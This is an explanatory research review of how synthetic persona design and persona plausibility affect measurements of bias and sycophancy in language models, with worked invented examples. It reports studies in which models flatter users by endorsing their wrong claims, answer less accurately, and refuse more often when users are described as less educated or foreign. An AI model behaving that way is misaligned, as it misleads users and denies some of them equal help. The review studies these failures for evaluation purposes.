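Sex seemed to make no difference in elections to Congress with even weighting, but with realistic profiles, being a woman hurt Republican candidates and helped Democratic ones. The candidate's party accounted for less than a fifth of the change for Democrats. The rest came from many other attributes, including views on defence, so correcting the party alone would not have been enough.

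These figures are less certain than they look. De la Cuesta and colleagues obtained the realistic estimates by fitting a statistical model to the original answers and using it to simulate new experiments. When they reweighted the original data instead, the effects for all candidates were similar, at −2.87 and +2.84, but both confidence intervals included zero, because the original experiment rarely showed people realistic candidates and so provided little information about them.

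Weighting does not always matter. The difference between the two averages is

population effect − even-grid effect = Σ effect(v) × [population share of v − grid share of v].

With the invented gaps of 2 points in common profiles and 12 in rare ones, the change in the average gap is 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) + 12 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −4, the drop from 7 to 3. If the gap were the same in every profile, the change would be zero however unrealistic the grid was. De la Cuesta and colleagues found almost no change for presidential candidates. Women did worse by similar amounts with all three sets of profiles because the effect of sex depended little on the other attributes.

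### Should everything else be equal?

Weighting changes how much each profile counts, but the test still compares people who are identical except for the attribute being tested. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that researchers don't have to make that comparison. In one example, a prosecutor decides whether to bring charges after reading an arrest file that gives the arrestee's race, neighbourhood and criminal record. If a Black arrestee and a white arrestee both live in a poor, mostly Black neighbourhood, only the Black one is typical of his racial group.

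When groups live very different lives, a researcher who makes everything else equal must therefore either use only the few profiles that are common in both groups, which leaves out most of their members, or use a wider range, which includes people who are unusual for one group or the other.

Leavitt's alternative is to let each group have its own typical attributes. Here is an invented example in which a model reads arrest files and the table shows how often it recommends charges:

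| Arrestee | Poor neighbourhood | Rich neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 60% | 44% |
| White | 56% | 40% |

With the neighbourhood held fixed, the gap is 4 points in both columns, so it is 4 points however the neighbourhoods are weighted. If 80% of Black arrestees and 20% of white ones came from the poor neighbourhood, the model would recommend charges for 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 44 = 56.8% of Black arrestees and 0.2 × 56 + 0.8 × 40 = 43.2% of white ones. The gap would then be 13.6 points, of which 4 come from the race in the file and 9.6 from the neighbourhood.

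Leavitt calls the first result the all-else-equal effect and the second the all-else-within-race effect. The average marginal component effect is a version of the first. The choice between them depends partly on what race is. If race is only group membership, changing the label changes everything relevant. But if it also includes the circumstances that tend to come with it, such as living in a heavily policed neighbourhood, removing those circumstances removes part of what is being studied.

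Whether a test finds bias can depend on how it handles attributes other than the one being tested. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters favour Hispanic candidates. He found a preference when the candidates' other attributes varied with their ethnicity, but could not distinguish the preference from zero when the candidates differed only in ethnicity.

Leavitt shows that researchers do not have to hold everything else equal for an experiment to be credible, though many do so because they believe it is required. The choice of file must not depend on which prosecutor will read it, and every profile that counts towards the result must appear in the experiment. But race does not have to be independent of neighbourhood, because the researcher can weight the results afterwards.

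This is easier with language models than with people. A prosecutor who has read one version of a file cannot read another as if for the first time, but a researcher can give the same model every version in separate conversations, as many times as necessary. The researcher can then publish the average answer for each combination of attributes, so that readers can calculate whichever effect they need.

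Comparing typical members of each group largely avoids surprise, since few of them are unusual. But it can count justified differences as bias. If one group has longer criminal records, a model that responds only to records will still show a gap. As a compromise, Leavitt's framework lets the researcher hold fixed whatever may legitimately affect the decision, such as the record, and let the rest vary. The researcher must judge what is legitimate, because no statistical method can determine that.

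### When the model fills in the rest of the person

A persona with only one attribute seems to avoid odd combinations. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) tested 19 such personas, including "a physically-disabled person" and "a Religious person", on four models that are now several generations old. The models answered questions from 24 datasets on subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. When GPT-3.5 Turbo played a physically disabled person, its average score was 33% lower than when it played an able-bodied one. In 58% of its errors as the disabled person, it declined to answer because of assumptions about the persona.

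None of the personas combined attributes, so none contained an implausible combination. But a persona can also clash with its task. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on college chemistry was 69% lower when it played a religious person than when it played "a human". The model may have assumed that a religious person wouldn't know chemistry. One of the three prompts encouraged such assumptions by telling the model to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities".

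Gupta and colleagues counted a persona as biased if accuracy fell significantly on at least one of the 24 datasets. By this standard, 80% of the personas were biased with their main model and 42% with GPT-4 Turbo. If each comparison had a 2.5% chance of showing a false drop, and the comparisons were independent, about 45% of unbiased personas would still be counted as biased. The true rate of false drops depends on details of the statistical test, but the 42% is weak evidence of bias by itself. Chance cannot explain the disabled persona's results, since its accuracy fell on nearly every dataset.

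In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, one attribute at a time, either a gender, a race or a political position. Each model made up the rest of the person, writing 100 personas for each attribute in each of four situations, and then made a decision as each persona. In one situation it chose whether to evacuate before a possible flood, and in another whether to train as an astronaut or a plumber.

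They measured bias as the difference between the highest and lowest rates of a decision across groups. Nearly every simulation showed a significant difference. More advanced models showed larger differences between groups in their decisions, even though they showed less bias when asked about the groups directly. The differences were generally in the same direction as those among real people, but much larger.

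Part of any such difference arises by chance, because the highest rate minus the lowest can never be negative. If every persona in six groups of 100 had a 50% chance of evacuating, the measured difference would average about 13 points. Li, Shirado and Das allowed for this when testing for significance, but chance can still make small real differences look larger than they are.

Their procedure doesn't check whether a persona is plausible before using it to make a decision. Impossible people are probably rare, since models tend to write likely ones, but stereotypes are a greater concern. The result resembles Leavitt's comparison of typical group members, except that the model determines what is typical. For the flood, the prompt also asked the model to describe how likely the person was to evacuate, so the persona could already contain the decision.

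A researcher could separate the label from the rest of the description by changing only the label in a finished persona. With invented results:

| Model wrote the description for | Label during the decision | Evacuate |
|---|---|---|
| A woman | Woman | 80% |
| A woman | Man | 76% |
| A man | Man | 60% |

The total difference is 20 points. The label accounts for 4 of them, and the other 16 come from what the model wrote about men and women. The personas in the middle row may be unusual for men, which could account for some of the 4 points.

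### When the researcher writes the whole person

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions, with a short biography of the user before each question. The biographies varied in the user's education, country of origin and command of English.

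One experiment used pairs of biographies that differed only in education, with the same hobbies and interests and very similar wording. Claude 3 Opus answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly without a biography. With one, its accuracy was:

| User | More educated | Less educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 94.1% | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| Iranian | 94.8% | 69.3% | 25.5 |

As with the invented common and rare profiles, the average gap depends on how many users of each kind there are. On an even grid, users with less education fare about 14 points worse on average. If 90% of users were American and 10% Iranian, the average gap would be 4.7 points, and neither average matches the gap for Americans or for Iranians.

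Of the other models, GPT-4 showed no significant differences, while Llama 3 did worse with every biography than with none. Llama 3 was 11 points less accurate for the less educated Iranian than for the more educated one, but 7 points more accurate for the less educated American. Averaging the two countries equally would give a gap of about 2 points and hide both effects.

Each cell in the table is based on a single biography, so details of that biography may explain some of the 25.5-point drop. With two other biographies of less educated Iranians, Claude answered about 80% of the science questions correctly, roughly 10 points more than with the first. The drop still looks real, since it appeared with all three. Refusals contributed to it. Across all the experiments, Claude refused less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when given no biography.

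Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried to make the biographies sound natural. They adapted some from the web pages of real PhD students and had GPT-4 write or adapt others, which they edited by hand. They also checked that the anonymised texts could not be traced to real people. These steps address style and privacy, but not how often the attributes occur together. Giving both biographies in a pair the same hobbies isolates the effect of education, but the hobbies may be more plausible for one than the other. Claude may also have judged it unlikely that a less educated Iranian would ask a chatbot exam questions in English. The experiment cannot separate the effect of that judgement from prejudice against the user.

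Informal tests of frontier models in 2026 gave more reassuring results on some questions. In one test, the researcher implied each user's social class through several consistent cues without stating it. One user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, while the other mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. When asked afterwards, Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated that the first earned roughly $800,000 to $1 million a year and the second about $85,000. Yet it had advised them to ask for almost the same salary, about $147,500 and $145,000. Claude Opus 5 showed a similar pattern. Book and travel recommendations, however, changed with cues about gender, such as emojis, although emojis may also signal a playful mood.

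These tests didn't check whether the personas were plausible, but the class cues were consistent, so surprise is unlikely to have affected the salary advice. For the same reason, the tests can't show what happens when cues conflict, as they would if a ski-lift operator in Aspen truthfully mentioned both the town and working double shifts. A further test could use four users, one for each combination of a rich or poor background with a rich or poor present life. If the two mixed users received worse advice than both of the consistent ones, class alone would be an unlikely explanation, because the mixed users' class cues fall between the two extremes.

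## What happens to tests of sycophancy?

Suppose the liberal accountant who wants more military spending asks the target model whether the defence budget should grow, and the model says no. A researcher who takes her for a typical liberal will count the answer as agreement, and so as possible sycophancy, while one who goes by her stated opinion will count it as disagreement. The model's score therefore depends on which of her attributes the researcher uses to define her side.

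That problem concerns the model she is talking to. A separate question is whether a model becomes more agreeable when it plays a persona. The answer matters for conversations with simulated users, because a user who gives in at the first objection puts little pressure on the target model.

### Tests based on biographies

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) included some of the earliest sycophancy tests for language models. Before each question, the user gives a short biography. One includes the words "I am a 38 year old PhD candidate in computer science at MIT" (quoted in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker et al., 2025). The tests measure how often the model gives the answer that such a user would prefer, and Perez et al. found that larger models gave that answer more often.

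Later work still uses these tests. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) ran three of the original question sets on GPT-5.4-mini. On the set about language research, the model sided with the user 71.7% of the time by default, 54.8% when told to put accuracy before agreement, and 89.5% when told to agree. If half the users take each side of a question, a model that ignores the biographies would side with the user 50% of the time.

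A biography can state the user's opinion, or it can describe the kind of person who usually holds that opinion. Many biographies do both. Here is an invented one in which the two conflict:

> I'm a 41-year-old accountant, and I've voted for liberals all my life. I also think the country should spend more on its military. Should the defence budget go up or down?

Without the second sentence, a model could only guess her opinion from her politics. With it, the model has two cues that point in opposite directions. The table shows how a model would answer four users if it followed only one of the cues:

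| User | Follows the stated opinion | Follows the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal, wants less spending | Down | Down |
| Conservative, wants more spending | Up | Up |
| Liberal, wants more spending | Up | Down |
| Conservative, wants less spending | Down | Up |

Only the incongruous users in the bottom two rows can show which cue the model follows, because both cues lead to the same answer for the typical users in the top two. A test needs both incongruous users, since a model that always says "down" would seem to follow identity with the liberal and opinion with the conservative.

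Real models may follow each cue to some extent. Suppose that a model favours higher spending in this share of its replies:

| | User wants more spending | User wants less spending |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 50% | 20% |
| Conservative | 70% | 40% |

A researcher who tested only typical users would find a 50-point gap, between 70% and 20%, and might attribute all of it to the stated opinions. In the full table, changing the opinion shifts the percentage by 30 points and changing the identity shifts it by 20.

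Leaving out unusual users can also make a model look more sycophantic than it is. In the invented population of 100 people, 24 of the 30 liberals do not want more military spending. A model that argued against higher spending with every liberal, whatever they said, would match the opinions of 80% of them. If the personas included only those 24 liberals, it would match 100%.

### Does identity or opinion matter more?

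Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, ran an experiment much like the two-by-two table:

1. GPT-4.1 wrote 450 political dilemmas and a short news item for each, with evidence for both sides. In one item, a higher minimum wage raises low earners' pay by 20%, but 12% of small businesses move away.
2. Thirteen models commented on each item under four conditions. They received no information about the user, only an identity, only an opinion, or both. The identities were summaries of nine political groups defined by Pew.
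3. Three judge models scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). Fu and colleagues then subtracted the score that the model received without any information about the user.

All 13 models moved towards the user's presumed politics when they knew only the identity. The table shows the distance between a model's shifts to the right and to the left for three of them:

| Model | Identity only | Opinion only |
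|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

The negative figure means Kimi moved away from the user's stated opinion. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between the two columns was −0.76, so the models that responded most to identity tended to respond least to opinion. A benchmark that used only stated opinions would rate Kimi as resistant to sycophancy, even though Kimi adapts strongly to the user's identity.

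In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' wrong opinions 63.7% of the time on average. Calling the user a beginner or an expert changed this by no more than 4.4 points for any model. That small effect may not carry over to political identity, which, unlike expertise, implies a particular answer.

The identities in Fu and colleagues' experiment also contained opinions. In the summary for one conservative group, 75% favour military strength over diplomacy, and military spending was one of the experiment's topics. On that topic, a model could shift its answer to the right by using the survey result it had just been given, without relying on a stereotype from its training.

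The average size of the shift was 3.9 to 5.0 points when identity and opinion conflicted, and 5.4 to 6.4 when they matched. These figures ignore direction, so they don't show whether the models followed the identity or the opinion. Fu and colleagues report that almost every model generally moved towards the stated opinion, but when a user from the Committed Conservatives group expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi moved 6.9 points to the right and GPT-OSS-120B moved 6.8.

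In those cases the persona's identity seems to have overridden its opinion, but the way the opinions were written may explain the result instead. GPT-4.1 wrote each one in the persona's voice, and when the assigned opinion clashed with the persona, it could change the opinion to fit. In one example, it was supposed to have a left-wing persona argue the right-leaning side of a debate about parental leave. The persona mentions a cousin whose boss let her rearrange her hours, but then calls the system rigged and concludes that paid leave should be "a right, not a favor". If GPT-4.1 made the opposite mistake with conservative personas, a model that moved to the right was simply agreeing with what the user had written.

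Two people checked 30 of these persona texts and judged that 78.3% clearly reflected the persona. The published results don't include the number that argued for the intended side. Researchers need incongruous users to separate the two cues, but a model that writes the messages may make those users less incongruous.

Fu and colleagues also conclude that the effects of the two cues are not additive, because both cues together shifted the models' replies by much less than the sum of their separate effects. Two problems weaken this evidence. The texts in the opinion-only condition avoided any hint of identity, so the conditions differed in wording as well as in the number of cues. The effect sizes also ignore direction, so any random difference between two replies counts as a shift. The sum of the separate effects therefore includes this noise twice, while the combined effect includes it only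 once.

### What changes when the model knows the user?

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real people instead of synthetic personas. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot for their everyday questions, sending an average of 90 queries each. Jain and colleagues then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with or without information about a student. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where readers had judged that the person asking was in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it did not even suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

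The table shows the rate of sycophantic replies without any context, and the estimated change in percentage points when the model received the student's conversations or a memory profile distilled from them:

| Model | No context | Conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
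| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Unrelated conversations of the same length also raised the rate, by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama, so information about the user doesn't explain all of these increases. The memory profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain part of their larger effect. Llama's figures cover only some of the students because Jain and colleagues excluded the 38% of real conversations for which it produced nonsense.

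Jain and colleagues also tested whether models adopt a user's political perspective. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained possible government policies with and without a student's conversations, and the student rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation reflected their own views. The conversations made no significant difference to the ratings on average. But the better a model could infer a student's politics, the more closely its explanations reflected the student's views. Ratings were about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.2 points higher for GPT-4.1 Mini when the model inferred the student's views very accurately than when it had no idea of them.

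A model that infers a user's opinions from a stereotype will mirror the wrong opinions if the user doesn't fit the stereotype. If a simulated liberal wants a larger army but hasn't yet said so, the model may argue for a smaller one to match the opinion it has inferred. A researcher who compares the reply with her profile will then wrongly classify the reply as independent. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

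*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the profile has to belong to the user. The study used 953 synthetic personas and 3,298 messages, each containing a claim that a model should not simply endorse. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote every message in a persona's voice and looked for an attribute that would make disagreement awkward. In one message, a student has built a college application essay around a doubtful statistic and has three days left to submit it.

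Fourteen models answered each message under several conditions. Without a profile, they agreed inappropriately about 22% of the time. Adding the matching profile raised this to about 29%. The rate rose for every model, with increases ranging from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues then replaced the profile with that of a very different persona, chosen by age group, gender, occupation, politics and race. The rate was almost the same as with no profile. Some of the resulting users must have been very odd, since a student's message about a college essay could follow the profile of someone with a career and children.

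This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing an implausible user. The result is mildly reassuring, because the mismatched profiles did not make models much more or less sycophantic on average. But the swap also made the profile less relevant. Claude had built each message around an attribute of the original persona, so only the original profile was likely to support it. The models may have ignored the swapped-in profile because it had nothing to do with the question, whether or not they noticed a contradiction.

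The wording of the message affected sycophancy more than the profile did. Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages whose writers seemed closed to criticism, and with 14.0% of those whose writers invited it. If a model playing an unusual user sounds too defensive or too open-minded, that tone could therefore distort the score more than the user's attributes do.

Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. A memory profile raised its sycophancy rate by 45 points in Jain and colleagues' test, but a matching profile raised it by only about 2 in Bhattacharjee and colleagues'. The tasks were different, only Jain and colleagues are known to have asked for personalisation in the prompt, and Gemini's starting rate was 30% in the first study and about 48% in the second. Differences this large between tests would make it hard to attribute a gap between two studies to how plausible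 their users were.

### Does playing a persona make a model more agreeable?

In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) tested models for sycophancy while the models played personas. They wrote 275 personas, ranging from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Thirteen open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters rated each persona's agreeableness on a 40-item questionnaire, then played the personas and responded to 4,950 opinions that invited agreement with questions such as "Don't you agree?" A program scored the replies by keyword as agreement (1), partial agreement (0.5) or disagreement (0).

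In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable personas agreed with the user significantly more often. The table includes three of those nine, followed by two models that showed the opposite pattern:

| Model | Correlation with agreeableness | Score without a persona | Average score with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| MiniCPM4 8B | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
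| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.48 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

The same nine models agreed more when playing a kind persona than a hostile one, but on average they agreed less with a persona than without one.

The abstract overstates the strongest result. It gives a difference of 2.33 standard deviations between more and less agreeable personas for SmolLM3 3B, but the paper's table of results gives 0.46 for that model and no more than 1.28 for any model.

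Whether this is sycophancy is also debatable. A model that accurately plays a mediator described as accommodating should agree more than one playing a confrontational critic. The prompts were about opinions, so a persona may also have agreed because it shared the user's view. To show that a role makes a model answer untruthfully, a researcher would need questions whose correct answers the model knows and the character would be expected to know.

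For a test with simulated users, this accuracy matters more than a low rate of agreement. Suppose the accountant is supposed to press a target model to support more military spending. If the model playing her drifts towards the liberal stereotype, she may end up wanting less spending, which the target model has recommended all along. The two then agree, even though the target model never changed its position. A researcher therefore has to track whether the target model changes its position, and in response to what, instead of counting how often the two agree at the end.

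Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid such drift by using fixed messages, so every target model faces the same user. But a single message cannot show how a model responds when a user keeps insisting.

### Are the users realistic, and is it really sycophancy?

Batzner and colleagues raise several objections to biography-based tests. The personas may not represent real users or resemble the way real users talk, and researchers may be biased in choosing them. The tests may also count legitimate personalisation as sycophancy, such as when a model gives a vegetarian a recipe that suits her diet.

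Jain and colleagues partly address the objection about realism by studying real users. Information about these users still made most of the models more sycophantic, so the effect does not depend on invented people. But the 38 students in the study do not represent the public, and they are too few to compare typical and unusual users. If one in five held an opinion at odds with the rest of their profile, that would be about eight people.

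Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that their synthetic personas express preferences more clearly and uniformly than real people do, which probably exaggerates the effect of a profile. The collection they used includes some preferences that go against stereotypes, but its creators filtered out contradictions within each persona. The main results combine stereotypical and unusual personas, so they don't show whether models treat the two kinds differently.

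The objection about personalisation affects some studies more than others. It has little force against Bhattacharjee and colleagues, because they counted agreement as a failure only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Three of them labelled 299 replies, and the automated grader matched their majority label on 92%. Jain and colleagues' advice test is also fairly safe from the objection, because forum readers had already judged the user to be in the wrong. For political explanations, they acknowledge that deciding when mirroring becomes excessive takes a value judgement.

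Fu and colleagues' test is the most vulnerable because its dilemmas have no correct answers and its prompt described the model's task as writing for a user with the given background. A model that adjusted its commentary to that background may have interpreted the prompt as a request to do so.

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine frontier models on advice, moral judgements and debates. Personalisation made the models more emotionally supportive, but whether it reduced their independence from the user's beliefs depended on the model's role.

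Another solution is to hide the user's identity. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) studies models that developers have adapted to the views of a particular group. It keeps demographic clues out of the sycophancy questions, so the models cannot adjust to a user's stated identity. This removes one source of confusion but also makes it impossible to measure how a model reacts to an identity.

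Incongruous users help with part of the problem by making it possible to distinguish stereotyping from flattery. If the model argues for the typical liberal view on defence because the accountant is liberal, it is stereotyping her, since she has just said that she disagrees with that view. If it sides with her stated view, it may be flattering her or legitimately adapting to her.

To separate flattery from personalisation, the researcher could have the persona make a factual mistake, such as saying that her country spends more on foreign aid than on its military when the reverse is true. The model could justifiably adapt its explanation of the figures to her background, but confirming the mistake would be flattery.

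Batzner and colleagues also object that none of the tests they reviewed measured how people perceive sycophantic replies. Naveed and Fain have since measured this in two experiments with about 400 people. Participants found the version of GPT-5.4-mini that put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the default. The version told to agree sided with users far more often than the default on the biography test, but participants did not rate it significantly higher. A higher score on such a test therefore does not necessarily mean that users like the model more.

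### Has anyone varied plausibility itself?

None of these studies varied only how plausible the user was. Fu and colleagues came closest with incongruous users, but they changed the wording of the opinion along with the identity. Bhattacharjee and colleagues kept the message the same but replaced the whole profile. Shah and colleagues varied how agreeable the personas were, which is different from varying how well their traits fit together.

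Fu and colleagues' materials would allow a cleaner test because they include 900 texts that express an opinion without revealing who wrote them. A researcher could place the same text after a liberal identity, a conservative one or none, so that no model could remove any clash between the identity and the opinion by rewriting the opinion. The identities should leave out any views on the text's topic.

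Impossible users need a different comparison, because a model should speak differently to a child than to an adult. These invented figures show how often a model endorses the same false claim about tax:

| User's age | Accountant | No occupation given |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 30% | 20% |
| 5 | 55% | 25% |

Being an accountant adds 10 points for the adult and 30 for the child. The extra 20 points come from the combination of age and occupation, not from either alone. The model may defer more to a user who could not exist, or it may be playing along because it takes the conversation for a game or a test.

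## How can implausible personas be detected?

Most checks take place before a test begins. Researchers write rules, ask a language model, compare the personas with population data, or ask people. Each method has its own weakness:

| Method | What it catches | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Contradictions that somebody thought of | Misses those that nobody thought of |
| Model judge | Contradictions that no rule mentions | Rejects unusual people who exist |
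| Population data | Traits that occur together too often or too seldom | Cannot show that a missing combination is impossible |
| Blind human judgement | Anything that strikes a reader as false | Misses errors that appear only across many personas |

A persona that passes all four can still behave strangely once it starts talking, so some researchers also check the finished conversations.

### Written rules

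PersonaGen, the system described in *Persona-Based Synthetic Data Generation Using Multi-Stage Conditioning with Large Language Models*, filters attribute combinations with a whitelist of those the program may produce. MatrAIx instead lists the combinations its program may not produce. Because a whitelist excludes any combination that nobody considered, it can leave out real people. A list of prohibitions lets those combinations through, including the impossible ones.

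Rules work best when a contradiction follows from arithmetic or law. For example, a 35-year-old persona who served fifteen years in the army and then taught for ten passes every check that compares only two attributes. A rule that adds those 25 years to a minimum enlistment age of 17 flags the persona, who would have to be at least 42.

Rules are less reliable when they express an expectation about people. *PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who use AI agents for their work. It rates each of its 70 occupations by how technical it is and never gives a highly technical occupation to a non-technical user. This is meant to prevent a user from pleading ignorance in one message and using expert jargon in the next. The paper supports the rule with one incoherent and one coherent example, which explain its purpose but don't show how often it is right. If the ratings treat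 the founder of a software company as highly technical, the rule excludes every founder who can't program. The paper also gives an estate agent with questions about valuing shares as an example of a poorly matched profile, although estate agents can own shares.

People can also misread an attribute when they write a rule. *A Large Language Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis* (Lim, Yun and colleagues, 2025) uses a six-year-old who owns a car as an example of an impossible combination. But the paper's dataset records whether a person's household owns a car, and many six-year-olds live in households that do. A rule based on that example and applied to that column would delete all of those children.

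### Model judges

After applying its rules, PersonaGen sends each profile to a language model, which labels the person "natural", "rare but plausible" or "implausible". The program discards only the implausible ones. It repeats the check after adding background such as education, religion and income, since a new attribute can clash with an old one. The middle label lets the model distinguish unusual people from implausible ones, and lets researchers count how many unusual people remain.

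CompanionSafe's filter has only two labels, but Liao and colleagues worded its prompt to keep unusual personas. They instructed GPT-4o to accept any combination with a reasonable chance of existing, not to reject a persona merely for being "statistically uncommon", and to explain its reasoning briefly. One example to accept was an older teacher who is separated, has unstable housing and gets no emotional support from anyone. The examples to reject included a school-age child who is married or works as a physician.

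Another example of a persona to reject was a school-age child whose main source of stress is marital conflict. This combination is implausible if the conflict is in the child's own marriage, but many children suffer from conflict between their parents, and a safety test for AI companions should probably include them.

HER-32B wrongly judged a neurotic, disagreeable accountant to be contradictory, and GPT-4o could make similar mistakes despite its carefully worded instructions. Liao and colleagues report very high agreement with human annotators (a kappa of 0.95) for the model that judges whether conversations are unsafe, but that figure does not cover the persona filter. The filter also runs before GPT-4o rewrites each profile as a short description. GPT-4o may add small details in that step, and the filter cannot catch any that contradict the profile.

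### How a good judge can distort a population

A judge can be right about most profiles and still change who is left. Suppose that 1,000 generated profiles include 100 impossible people, 200 rare but real ones and 700 ordinary ones. These error rates are invented:

| Profiles | Number | Share the judge flags | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 100 | 95% | 95 | 5 |
| Rare but real | 200 | 30% | 60 | 140 |
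| Ordinary | 700 | 2% | 14 | 686 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 169 | 831 |

The judge correctly classifies 92% of the profiles and reduces the share of impossible people from 10% to 0.6%. But it also removes 74 real people, 60 of them rare. Rare people make up 16.8% of the remaining pool, compared with 22.2% (200 out of 900) if the judge were perfect.

A review has to include the rejected profiles, because reading only the surviving ones would not reveal that real people had been rejected. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with about 99 of 100 surviving profiles, but would find about 44 real people among 100 rejected ones.

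When fewer of the profiles are impossible, a larger share of the same judge's rejections are mistakes. If a more careful sampling method produced 10 impossible profiles, 220 rare ones and 770 ordinary ones, the judge would remove about 10 impossible profiles and 81 possible ones, so nearly nine out of ten rejections would be mistakes.

Researchers can estimate a judge's error rates even though nobody knows in advance which profiles are impossible. They can give the judge profiles of real survey respondents and count any rejection as a false alarm, unless the respondent's answers were recorded wrongly. To measure misses, they can change one attribute of a real profile to create a contradiction, such as changing an accountant's age from 41 to 5. Researchers should count false alarms separately for respondents with unusual combinations of attributes. About 320 such respondents would be enough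 to estimate a false-alarm rate of 30% to within five percentage points.

### Showing the judge similar people

A model judge may do better if it can compare a profile with real ones. Kapenekakis, Thomsen and colleagues (2026), in *Amalgam*, use this method for synthetic records of hospital patients, households and students:

1. A program finds the real records most similar to the synthetic one.
2. A language model reads them and rates the synthetic record's realism from 1 to 5.
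3. The model also rates real records that it has not seen before, which provides a baseline.

To measure similarity, the program adds up the values that two records share and gives rare values more weight:

similarity = sum, over all shared values, of 1 / (share of people with that value).

This could help an incongruous persona. In the invented population of 100 people, 30% are liberal and 40% want more military spending. A liberal who wants more military spending has a similarity of 1/0.30 + 1/0.40 = 5.8 to liberals who share her view, 3.3 to liberals who don't, and 2.5 to non-liberals who do. A survey of 1,000 people from this population would include about 60 liberals who share her view, and they would be at the top of the list, so the judge would see that such people exist.

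For a five-year-old accountant, the list would contain adult accountants and five-year-olds without jobs, which makes the contradiction easy to see. But one very rare attribute can determine most of the ranking. If the liberal also keeps bees, and one person in 1,000 does, sharing that hobby adds 1,000 points. Every other beekeeper in the data would then rank above the liberals who share her view on defence.

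Across four datasets, Amalgam's records averaged 3.8 for realism, and records from a purely statistical method averaged 3.3. Real records averaged 4.4 according to the results section, or 4.7 according to the abstract. With either figure, the judge gave some real records less than the maximum score, so scores for synthetic records need to be compared with scores for real ones.

The comparison favours Amalgam, because one model, Qwen3 8B, both wrote its records and judged them. The writing prompts also included an instruction to adjust any value that would make a record unrealistic, so the same model was likely to rate the results as realistic. Although Amalgam's records looked more realistic individually, they preserved the relationships between attributes across the population less well, scoring 0.40 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.60 for the statistical method.

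### Feasibility and diversity

Population synthesis has two measures for this problem. Kim and Bansal call them feasibility and diversity, and calculate them as precision and recall:

feasibility = generated people whose combination occurs in the reference data / all generated people

diversity = people in the reference data whose combination the generator produced / all people in the reference data.

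Suppose the reference data contain ten people, five with combination A, three with B, one with C and one with D. A program generates six people with A, three with B and one with X, which is not in the data. The program's feasibility is 9/10, and its diversity is 8/10 because it generated no one with C or D.

Kim and Bansal needed a population in which they knew every combination, so they pooled three Korean travel surveys covering about 1.07 million people and treated them as the whole population. Each person had 13 attributes, such as age, income and type of work. They trained their programs on a random 5% of these people. That sample contained 11.7% of the combinations in the full dataset, but 56.4% of the people in the full dataset had one of those combinations.

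Lim and colleagues later tested language models on the same surveys. The table includes results from both studies:

| Method | Feasibility | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Copy people from the 5% sample | 100% | 56.4% |
| Bayesian network, a graph of dependencies | 73.7% | 78.4% |
| Kim and Bansal's most feasible type of neural network | 89.0% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o, given a few example records | 84.6% | 50.2% |
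| Small language model trained on the sample, attributes in random order | 90.8% | 80.3% |
| The same model, attributes ordered by their dependencies | 95.3% | 76.0% |

GPT-4o covered fewer people than copying the sample would have. This fits the evidence that language models favour typical people when they write personas. The small model, a version of GPT-2 with 82 million parameters, did much better after training on about 50,000 real records. Raising its temperature increased diversity and lowered feasibility.

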